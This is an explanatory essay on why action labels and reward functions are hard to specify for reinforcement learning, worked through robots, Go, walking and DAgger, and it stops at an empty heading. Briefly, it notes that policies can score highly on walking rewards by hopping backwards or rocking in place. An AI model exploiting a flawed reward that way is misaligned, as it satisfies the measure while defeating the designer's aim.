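# Why action labels and hand-written rewards are both hard to specify for reinforcement learning agents

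## Two ways to teach an agent: action labels and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error, using a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent may steer a robot, play a board game or write text, making a series of decisions that each change the circumstances of the next. Engineers rarely write the rules for such behaviour by hand, because the rules would have to turn raw camera images or joint readings into motor commands. The agent learns instead, so it needs a signal of what counts as doing well. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a human expert typically provides this signal. The expert can demonstrate the task, so that the agent copies the expert's actions, or can reward and penalise what the agent does.

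Action labels and hand-written rewards both require knowledge that people often lack. Most people can tell a good walking gait from a bad one, but few could give the right torque for the left knee at a given instant, and even fewer could write a formula for walking well.

### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to get from one wall of a room to a door in the opposite wall, with a table in between. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, including its position and heading, where the table stands, and whether someone is walking past. The *observation* is the part of the state that the robot's sensors report. A forward-facing camera misses a person coming up from behind, so two different states can produce the same observation. Much of the theory assumes that the agent observes the full state. Santana also assumes this, but notes that the same algorithms run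 on observations too, though the missing information may reduce performance somewhat.

At each step the robot takes an *action*, here a short move forward or a turn to either side. Other agents choose actions from a continuous range, such as the torque at each joint of a leg. The *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In general it gives a probability to each action, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, written θ. A *trajectory* is the sequence of observations and actions that results when the robot follows its policy, here from the wall until it reaches the door or hits the table.

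A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. Let the robot receive +10 on reaching the door, −10 on hitting the table and 0 at every other step, with either event ending the run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the door on its fifth step earns a return of 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56, and one that arrives on its tenth step earns 3.87. The reward function has no term for speed, but discounting still favours the quicker crossing. With γ = 1, the two crossings would earn the same return. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, so nothing would favour moving towards the door until the robot was one step away.

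This set-up relies on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that a designer can express a goal as the maximisation of accumulated reward. The hypothesis concerns whether a suitable reward function exists, but most of the trouble with rewards comes from trying to write one down.

### Reward and value

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Suppose that a robot close to the table, under its current policy, reaches the door in five steps on 80% of attempts and immediately hits the table on the other 20%. The value of that spot is 0.8 × 6.56 + 0.2 × (−10), or about 3.25. If the robot switches to a more cautious policy that always takes a seven-step detour, the value of the same spot rises to 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.31, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

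The agent therefore has to estimate value from the rewards it receives. Value depends on the reward function, the policy and how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions. The agent can estimate it by averaging the returns of many trajectories, or by using the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For a robot that heads straight for the door, the value is 10 one step away, 9 two steps away and 8.1 three steps away. A single reward at the door thus gives positions across the whole room values that decrease with distance.

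Even teaching material can confuse reward with value. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Northwestern University, Pardo (2023) shows a slide on which the teacher provides the "VALUE" of each state. In standard usage the teacher provides the reward, which is a very different job. A teacher who could state the best return still attainable after each action in every state would already know the right action everywhere. The agent would only have to pick the action with the highest number, so the teacher would in effect be providing action labels.

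Supplying a reward takes much less knowledge than labeling actions. A referee can record who won a game of Go without knowing how good a particular opening move was. The learning algorithm has to estimate that from the results of many games.

### The two training objectives

An *action label* is the action a teacher says is right in a particular state. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the teacher performs, and it provides a label at every step. If a person steers the robot across the room with a joystick, each recorded pair of state and joystick command is a labelled example.

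*Behaviour cloning* fits a policy to such pairs by supervised learning, the kind of machine learning in which every training example comes with its answer. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the policy here as a classifier, with states as inputs and actions as labels. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the same procedure as a regression problem and points out that it involves no explicit model of the reward. Given M labelled pairs of a state s and an action a, the training problem is:

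minimise over θ: (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ))

Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average difference between the policy's output f and the teacher's action in the states the teacher visited. The loss ℓ measures this difference. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, Santana uses the squared distance between the policy's action and the teacher's. For a choice from a list, the loss is −ln π(a | s, θ), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the teacher's action. If the teacher went left around the table, a policy that gives "left" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 at that step, and a policy that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30.

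Reinforcement learning replaces the error with the return. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) states the objective, for a reward function R, in this form:

maximise over π: J(π, R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The goal is to find the policy whose trajectories earn the highest discounted return on average. E denotes this average, which covers the different places where the robot may start, the randomness in its own choices and the unpredictable behaviour of its surroundings.

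Behaviour cloning averages over the states in the teacher's demonstrations, while reinforcement learning averages over the states that the policy itself reaches. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that the cloning loss ignores how earlier actions determine later states, so a policy with a small error in the teacher's states may still make large errors when it runs on its own.

At each step, an action label gives the right action, regardless of what the agent would have done. A reward measures only how good the agent's chosen action was, not whether another would have been better, so a reinforcement learning agent, unlike a cloned policy, has to try alternatives.

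The return, however, is the same for any two routes that work equally well. Suppose the way around the right of the table is exactly as short as the way around the left. A policy that goes right nine times in ten has a loss of 2.30 against a teacher who went left, even though it reaches the door just as soon and gets the same return. Stanford University's lecture slides *Learning Rewards* list mimicking the expert's actions without reasoning about outcomes as one of the limits of direct imitation.

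### What each signal asks of the teacher

A teacher who supplies action labels must know the right action in every state the agent may meet, including states a competent teacher seldom enters, such as the robot being wedged against a table leg. Santana writes that behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations are enough to infer the correct action for any given state. The teacher must also express the action in terms of the agent's body. If a person and a robot have different degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), the person's movements do not translate directly into commands for the robot's motors. When DeepMind (2017) announced a Go program that trained without human games, it observed that for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

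A teacher can supply a reward without knowing how to do the task, but has to express it as a formula. Pardo's lecture names several conditions that make this formula hard to write. It has to use states as the agent perceives them. A person can see that the robot has reached the door, but the robot has a camera and a counter on its wheels, and a reward computed from wheel rotations would also reward the robot for spinning its wheels on a wet floor. The formula should also match what people value. Finally, the designer has to write it before seeing any behaviour, and so has to anticipate whatever the agent might do. The reward function for the room has no term for people, so a trajectory in which the robot knocks someone over on its way to the door still earns the full 10.

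Pardo's last condition holds within a single training run, but designers can and do change the reward between runs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual practice as a loop in which designers propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour, revise the reward and start again. The paper calls this trial and error laborious and error-prone even for experts. It also describes a trade-off in every revision. A reward that is easy to learn from may miss the designer's aim, while one that matches the aim closely, such as a single signal on completion, may come too rarely to learn from. The +10 at the door has the second problem, because a robot that starts out moving at random in a large room may hardly ever get there.

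The extent of this problem depends on the setting. Computer games often have a score that an agent can train on directly. In robotics, dialogue and driving, the true objective is often hard to specify, as Liu notes in *Reward Learning*. Designers in these fields often use a proxy instead, a measurable quantity that they hope will rise and fall with the true objective.

### When the teacher can only recognise good behaviour

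For some tasks, a teacher can supply neither action labels nor a reward formula but can still recognise good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty with labels: people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Pardo's lecture on the paper describes the difficulty with rewards, saying that people can "only recognize desired behavior, but not reliably apply numerical rewards to it". Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two short clips of the agent's behaviour was better, and trained the agent from those comparisons.

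Recognising good behaviour requires less knowledge than labelling or scoring, but it takes up the teacher's time because someone has to watch the agent act before judging it. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered it impractical for a person to serve directly as the reward function for all of it.

Three tasks show how unevenly these difficulties fall.

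In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and the reward is easy to write. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) gives the reward for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every position before the end. Labeling the right move in each position is harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, with roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, and Pardo asks what the "right" third move of a game would be.

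Walking is hard to label for a similar reason, since many places to put a foot on a lawn work equally well. Its reward is also easy to write badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that scripted policies could hop while facing backwards or rock in place and still score highly on the standard walking and crawling rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid.

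Action labels and rewards are both hard to specify for a robot learning to scramble an egg, an example that Christiano and colleagues use. A cook's wrist movements can't serve directly as commands for the robot's joints. Almost anyone can look into the pan and judge the result, but it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would identify a well-scrambled egg. It is also unclear how much reward the robot should get for picking up a whisk instead of a fork.

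## Labelling the right move in Go

Go has fixed rules, no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a definite outcome if both sides play perfectly. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, call the function that gives this outcome the optimal value function. With this function, "the right move" can be defined exactly as any move that keeps the best outcome still available. But nobody can compute the function on the full board, and on small boards, where researchers have computed it, a position often has many right moves.

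### Perfect play on small boards

A program can find perfect play by working backwards from finished games, whose scores are known. Each earlier position takes the score of the best move available there, back to the empty board. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, points out that this would solve Go in principle. In practice, Go has far too many positions for any computer to do this.

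*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports exact results for most boards of up to 30 points, under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier whole-board position. On the 5×5 board, Black can start in the centre and end up with all 25 points whatever White does. A reply at any of the other 24 points therefore loses by the same margin, so a teacher could label any of them as correct. A human teacher might still recommend a reply that sets a trap, but that advice relies on Black making a mistake.

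On the 4×7 board, the right moves depend on the repetition rule. Earlier researchers published a line of best play under a more lenient rule, ending with Black owning all 28 points. After Black's 25th move in that line, every White reply loses all 28 points under the lenient rule, so all are equally good. Under the stricter rule, White has two replies that refute Black's play, one of which holds Black to a 3-point win. Every other reply, including the published one, loses all 28.

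The computation needed to solve Go grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving a 6×6 board would take about 50 days on one of their machines. A tournament board has 361 points, and if the computation kept growing tenfold for every three points, solving it would take about 10¹⁰⁸ times as long as solving the 6×6 board.

Tournament play also makes more moves equally good, because only winning counts. White receives extra points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. On the 5×6 board, Black wins by 4 points with best play, so with a komi of 1.5 Black could waste two points and still win.

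The best move under perfect play may also be the wrong label for a learner who won't play perfectly afterwards. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag that can run across the whole board. Starting the chase may be right for a player who can see where it ends but wrong for one who will lose track halfway. As the last section explained, the value of a state depends on the policy followed from it. A teacher labelling moves for a beginner and one labelling them for a champion could therefore label the same position differently and both be right.

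Researchers have used the moves of strong players as substitute labels, since game servers hold millions of them. Igami, an economist, interprets a network trained on these moves as an estimate of how likely a player is to pick each move in a given position. This probability does not measure how good the move is.

### Two equal moves and one blunder

Suppose a position offers two moves, A and B, that win equally often, and that experts choose each of them half the time. A policy that always plays A plays the position perfectly but matches the expert's move in only half of the recorded games. No other policy can match the expert more often, because nothing in the position indicates which move the expert chose.

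The training loss has a similar limit. If the policy gives A a probability of p and B the rest, its average loss (the cross-entropy between the experts' choices and the policy) is:

L(p) = −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the policy plays A with probability p = ½. A policy that plays A nine times in ten has a loss of 1.20, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches 1. All these policies win equally often, so training on the labels pushes a policy that always plays A towards an even mixture without changing how often it wins. More data won't bring the loss below 0.69. With k equally good and equally popular moves, the best match rate is 1/k and the lowest loss is ln k.

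A policy with a high match rate can also play poorly. According to Silver, Huang and colleagues, a game lasts about 150 moves, or 75 for each player. Suppose that experts agree on the right move in every position, and that a policy assigns a probability of 0.99 to this move and 0.01 to a blunder that loses the game. Its match rate is 99% and its loss is 0.01. Its chance of playing 75 moves without a blunder is 0.99⁷⁵, or 47%, so it loses more than half its games against an opponent who punishes every blunder.

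The loss doesn't capture this because it penalises a wrong prediction equally whether the move is harmless or loses the game. On the 4×7 board, a single wrong reply turns a 3-point defeat into a 28-point one. A mistake can also take a cloned policy into positions that never arise in expert games, where further mistakes are more likely. Knowing how many points a player's mistakes lose therefore helps in judging the player's strength. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) estimates strength by comparing a player's moves with those of models that imitate several skill levels, and also uses the points the player loses relative to a strong program's moves.

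### Predicting expert moves

Early move predictors were weak players. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, describe a neural network from 2003 that predicted 25% of professionals' moves and consistently lost to GNU Go, a conventional Go program. Their deeper networks predicted 41.1% of moves in one collection of games and 44.4% in another, and consistently beat GNU Go.

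Clark and Storkey withheld the preceding moves from their networks. A network given those moves can match expert moves more often by using a rule of thumb, such as playing near the last stone, without learning to evaluate the position. Relying on that rule could also hurt its play in real games, where the opponent may be much weaker than an expert.

Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network on games from the KGS Go server. The dataset contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between players of varying rank, and the network's input included how recently each stone had been played. The network chose the recorded move in 55% of positions it hadn't seen in training. One of the researchers, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, tried the same task on a random sample and scored 52%, plus or minus 5.8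 points.

A strong player agreed with the labels only about half the time. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes in the recorded games, since many of the players were weaker than 6 dan. But we would also expect this score if many positions offered several good moves.

The researchers also measured how often each network beat GNU Go when it simply played its most probable move:

| Player | Recorded moves matched | Games won against GNU Go |
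|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Clark and Storkey's 8-layer network | 44.4% | 86% |
| 6-dan human | 52% ± 5.8 | 100% |

Among networks of the same design, those that predicted moves more accurately played much better. This relationship did not hold across different kinds of player. Clark and Storkey's network matched fewer moves than the 3-layer network with 128 filters but beat GNU Go far more often, although the two teams may not have measured accuracy on the same games. The human matched no more moves than the best network but won every game.

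AlphaGo began with the same kind of training. Its network learned from 30 million KGS positions and predicted 57.0% of expert moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues then made a copy of the network and continued training it by self-play, using the result of each game as the reward. The two training rules differ by one factor:

from expert moves: Δθ ∝ ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

from self-play: Δθ ∝ z ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

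Here ∇ ln π(a | s, θ) is the change in the network's parameters that most increases the probability of move a. In the first rule, a is the expert's move, and training always makes it more likely. In the second rule, a is the move the network played, and z is the reward for the game, +1 or −1. Training makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely, even the good ones. But over many games, the good moves appear more often in wins.

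AlphaGo's self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network it had started from. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program that simulated 100,000 continuations per move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11% against Pachi at that setting. The two AlphaGo networks had the same structure, so the gain came from training the second one towards a different goal.

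DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, allowed a more direct comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network entirely by self-play, starting from random moves, and another of the same design on human games from the KGS Go server. The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of moves in unseen KGS games and 54.3% in a collection of professional games. The self-play network predicted 49.0% of the professional moves after three days of training, and a larger version 51.3% after 40 days.

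The self-play network nevertheless produced the stronger player. With both networks guiding the same kind of search, it overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours. It also predicted the winners of the professionals' games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. A network can therefore match fewer of the professionals' moves and still play better. The self-play network chose the professional's move 49.0% of the time even though it had never seen a human game. The KGS games were between amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network trained only on professional games would have played.

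### Move 37

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts from two DeepMind researchers, David Silver and Marc Lanctot, of the famous move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone. Silver explains that players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Lanctot, watching with colleagues in London, recalls spending the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be.

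Expert labels would have marked the move as unlikely, because experts had learned to avoid it. A policy trained only to copy those labels would have been unlikely to play it.

AlphaGo did use a policy network that was first trained on human moves, but its search could settle on a move that the network considered unlikely. The search simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step, it follows the move with the highest sum of the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. For a move with P = 0.4 that the search has tried 399 times, P/(1 + N) is 0.4/400, or 0.001, the same as for an untried move with P = 0.001. The search therefore tries unlikely moves eventually, and it keeps returning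 to them if the resulting positions look good.

AlphaGo won the game, and Silver gives the move much of the credit, though one win isn't enough to tell how much a single move contributed. Later human play is better evidence that the move was good. Silver says that players now regard the idea as reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Players have also learned from AlphaGo Zero, which rediscovered human joseki (standard corner sequences) during training, then dropped some in favour of its own variants, which top players now study. A label taken from expert play can therefore go out of date as the experts learn.

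### Search as a source of labels

Human labels were still a useful start for AlphaGo. Each recorded move gives immediate feedback, while self-play gives none until the game ends. Human moves also help show which moves are worth considering. The recorded move was among the ten most probable choices of Maddison and colleagues' network 94% of the time, so a search can examine far fewer moves. Inside AlphaGo's search, the human-trained network worked better than the stronger self-play network. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

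A later version, AlphaGo Master, also started from human games and beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed inputs, which AlphaGo Zero did not, so the human labels may not explain the whole difference.

AlphaGo Zero replaced human labels with labels from its own search. Its network takes a position and returns a probability p(a) for each move and an estimate v of who will win. During self-play, the search runs 1,600 simulations before each move, guided by p and v. The share of simulations that begin with each move becomes the label for that position. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search tries them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The label is then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and training shifts the network towards the second move. The next search uses the improved network, so it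 can look further along the better lines.

Silver and colleagues train the network to minimise this loss, where q(a) is the search's label and z is the result of the game:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ q(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second, which is the cross-entropy from behaviour cloning, trains it to match the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. For the human-trained network, the researchers used the same formula with q(a) set to 1 for the expert's move, and gave less weight to predicting the winner. AlphaGo Zero is thus trained partly on action labels, but these labels come from search and improve along with the network. Unlike a single human move, they can also show that two moves are equally good, because the search can divide its simulations between them.

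The quality of the labels depends on the evaluations used to produce them. The network starts out random, so v is meaningless at first and gives the search little guidance. Training corrects v by comparing it with z, the actual result. If the program often scored games wrongly, v would reproduce the errors, the search would favour moves that lead to wrongly scored positions, and the network would learn to play those moves from the labels.

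Go's rules make a reliable z possible, but the researchers still had to choose the scoring method and resignation threshold carefully. Human players usually stop early and agree on which stones are dead, so their scoring methods can fail to give a result when a program ends a game before the borders are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any final board. The program also resigned games that seemed hopeless to save computation, which risked recording a loss in a game it could have won. To measure how often this happened, the researchers had it play 10% of games to the end, and they set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were mistaken.

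Even the rule on repetition can change the winner. In the 4×7 position described earlier, after White's best reply, Black wins by 28 points under one rule and by 3 under the other. With a komi of 7.5, z would win for Black under the first rule and lose under the second.

The result of a Go game is a sparse reward, one number for the whole game, but a program that can simulate Go perfectly can play as many games as it needs. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

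### Human moves after AlphaGo

Search can also help predict what people will play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that Go networks trained only to imitate top players had reached only a middling expert level on online servers. They trained a network on professional games and added a short search that stayed close to the network's own choices, which raised its prediction accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. Across their chess and Go experiments, some settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of games against the network without search, so a small gain in accuracy can accompany a large gain in strength.

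The extra accuracy seems to come from the calculation that strong players do. Carlson (2026) tested this in *Matilda* by giving search results to a model built on a network that imitates human Go players. This cut the prediction loss on professionals' moves by 1.8% for games from 2014–15 and 2.2% for games from 2025, but made almost no difference for amateurs ranked 5 dan and above. The two figures for professionals are statistically indistinguishable, so the effect probably isn't just due to today's players memorising computer moves. Professionals' moves evidently reflect some calculation that the imitation network missed, though the effect is small and the model learned from only about 40,000 professional decisions.

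*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the human positions but replaces the human labels. The researchers took 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, and had KataGo, an open-source Go program, search each one and rank up to ten candidate moves. They used the results to train a language model called LoGos to explain its reasoning and choose a move. In the reinforcement learning stage, KataGo's top choice earns up to 1, the next two up to 0.8, and the other candidates up to 0.6. The model loses part of this reward if it misjudges the chance of winning or picks a lower-ranked move that is much worse than the best one. Any other answer in the correct format earns 0.1.

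This gives credit for several good moves in the same position and partly reflects how much worse a weaker move is. The accompanying test is cruder because it counts any of KataGo's candidate moves as correct. The smaller version of LoGos scored 88.1%, but a network that imitates beginners also scored 67.4%. A label broad enough to include every reasonable move therefore also accepts many of the moves a beginner would play. Ma and colleagues also had LoGos play full games, and it played at a level comparable to that of professionals.

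## Labelling actions in walking and other movement

A record of a Go game contains the actions that a Go program has to choose, but a video of a person walking shows where the legs went and not the muscle forces that moved them. Walkers can't report these forces either, because they aren't aware of them. *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (2024) trains a network on such videos anyway, by putting a placeholder wherever an action is missing and leaving those places out of the training loss. The network can then learn from the videos how a walking body moves, but it has to learn motor commands from other recordings that contain them.

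### What a label for walking would contain

At each time step, a walking robot's policy sends one number to each motor. Suppose a humanoid has 20 motors and its policy sends 50 sets of commands a second. One minute of walking then takes 60,000 numbers. A teacher who spent five seconds choosing each number would need 83 hours to label that minute.

The numbers can be torques, but often they are target angles. A controller in the robot then works out the torque, typically by the proportional-derivative (PD) rule:

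torque = k_p × (target angle − current angle) − k_d × joint speed

The stiffness k_p pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the damping k_d slows its motion. A joint under load settles short of its target. If a knee has a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian and has to hold up a load of 20 newton-metres, its target must be 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, past the angle the designer wants. The right labels therefore depend on the robot's weight and its controller, so even a perfect recording of a person's knee angles would give the wrong ones.

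Because human and robot bodies differ, researchers also *retarget* recorded movements, adapting them to the robot's body. Retargeting gives the poses the robot should pass through, but not the commands that would take it through them without falling.

### Two good footsteps and a bad average

In Go, a policy that picks any one of several equally good moves still plays well. When actions are continuous, a policy can also output the average of two good actions, which may be a bad action.

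Suppose a hole lies straight ahead of a walker and extends 20 degrees to either side. Half the demonstrators place their next foot 30 degrees to the left and half place it 30 degrees to the right. If a policy outputs the angle a, with right as positive, its average squared error is:

L(a) = ½(a − 30)² + ½(a + 30)² = a² + 900

The loss is lowest at a = 0, which puts the foot in the hole. A policy that always steps 30 degrees to the right avoids the hole, yet its loss is 1,800, twice the loss at a = 0. More demonstrations don't help. If 70% of the demonstrators went left, the loss would be lowest at 12 degrees to the left, which is still in the hole.

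A policy can avoid this by representing a distribution of actions. Diffusion and flow policies, two kinds of generative model, start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several passes. Some starting numbers can lead to a step left and others to a step right. Many researchers thought this ability explained why such policies do well in robotics.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation on 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising*. They trained flow policies and ordinary regression policies with the same network designs, and the two did about equally well on most tasks. The flow policies were clearly better only on a few tasks that need high precision, such as inserting a part. In one task, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round either side of it. Even where both sides were equally good, the flow policy's actions formed a single cluster.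 Replacing its randomly sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered its success rate only from 97% to 95%.

The researchers also collected new demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, which left no alternative actions to average. The flow policies still succeeded more often than the regression policies (72% versus 64%). The gap was wider with the original human demonstrations (78% versus 58%), so variation among those demonstrations may explain part of it.

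The arithmetic in the hole example holds only when both labels occur with the same observation. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, and a slight turn of the body may reveal which way a person is going, so harmful averaging is probably rarer in practice than the example suggests.

### How small errors compound

As in Go, a cloned policy's small mistakes can lead it into states without labels, where it is likely to make larger ones. This is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of time steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Then:

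extra cost compared with the teacher ≤ T²ε

For a walk of 100 time steps and an error of 0.001, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the time step in which it happened, the bound would be Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the walk to 200 time steps raises the first bound to 40 but the second only to 0.2.

The square arises because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A policy can have an average error of 0.001 over 100 time steps by going wrong at the first step in one run out of ten and otherwise matching the teacher. If that mistake knocks the robot over, the run loses all 100 time steps, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 time steps. If the same errors were spread evenly over the walk, many falls would come later and lose fewer time steps, and the expected loss would be about 5.

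The penalty is much smaller if mistakes are easy to correct. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. A stumble that loses three time steps gives u = 3 and a bound of 0.3. But this ε is the error in the states the policy itself reaches, and behaviour cloning trains the policy only in the teacher's states.

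In one experiment, they cloned a person's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. More laps of demonstration didn't improve the policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because its teacher always jumped from some distance away and so never showed how to get free.

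### Labelling the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects labels in the states the learner reaches:

1. The teacher performs the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. That policy controls the agent, and the system records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of these states with the action that the teacher would have taken.
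4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and training on the combined data produces the next policy.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After 15 rounds, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the best version travelled 3,030 units on average, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The teacher for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could label any state accurately because it could read the game's internal state and simulate the future.

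A human teacher finds this much harder. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. A pilot avoids trees early, so the pilot's own flights contain no hard turns close to a trunk, which a less skilled policy needs to learn. To collect examples of these turns, the pilot moved a joystick while the learned policy flew the drone. Because the joystick had no effect on the flight, the pilot got no feedback and tended to turn too far. The researchers added a line to the video to show where each command would lead. The pilot also reacted too late to the drone's unexpected turns, so the researchers replayed the video at a third of its speed for labelling. The pilot took over when a crash was likely, so the most dangerous states went unlabelled.

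With this method, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 km of flight. But the pilot had to supply only one number at a time, the drone's speed to the left or right.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. The arm had two controls, rotation and extension. Each student trained one policy by giving 60 demonstrations with a game controller. For a second policy, trained with DAgger, the student gave 20 demonstrations and then labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts, using a mouse and a half-speed video. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for the DAgger policies.

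The researchers then had five of the students drive the arm and afterwards label the same trajectories with the mouse. The correlation between a student's labels and their driving was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension. The pilot study was small, but its participants were already familiar with robotics, and they couldn't reliably state afterwards what they had done with two controls. Labelling a walking robot's mistakes would require giving the right command for each of 20 joints while the robot topples sideways with its feet crossed.

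### When behaviour cloning escapes the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the quadratic penalty is often avoidable without new labels. They assume that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, that some policy the learner can represent matches the teacher exactly, and that one set of parameters serves every time step, as in most neural network policies. Training uses the same logarithmic loss as the Go networks. If the learner chooses among N policies using n demonstrations, and the total reward lies between 0 and R, then with probability 1 − δ:

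lost reward ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14R. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the end, the policy loses at most 0.14, however long the task. If each time step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of time steps, and the bound grows in proportion to the task's length rather than the square of that length.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, which starts from a given error per time step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the policy departs from the teacher at any point in a run. In the 100-step walk example, that probability was one in ten, and multiplying it by the number of time steps gave the loss of 10. Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed to reduce the probability to one in ten need not grow with the length of the walk. A longer walk offers more chances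 to go wrong, but each demonstration also provides more labels for the same parameters.

The results depend on the assumption that the learner can represent the teacher's policy. The kart and drone policies were linear functions of image features, which probably couldn't reproduce a person's steering. Laskey and colleagues found the same dependence in 100 simulated grid worlds, where DAgger did better than plain demonstrations when the learner's policy was a linear classifier, but the two methods did equally well when it was a deep decision tree.

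A teacher who takes different actions in the same state can bring the quadratic penalty back. In the worst case, doubling the length of the task then requires four times as many demonstrations. But the penalty depends on how much the teacher's choices differ in value, so two equally good ways round a hole add nothing to it. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, labelling the learner's states can't improve on demonstrations for every class of policies.

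### Why continuous actions are harder

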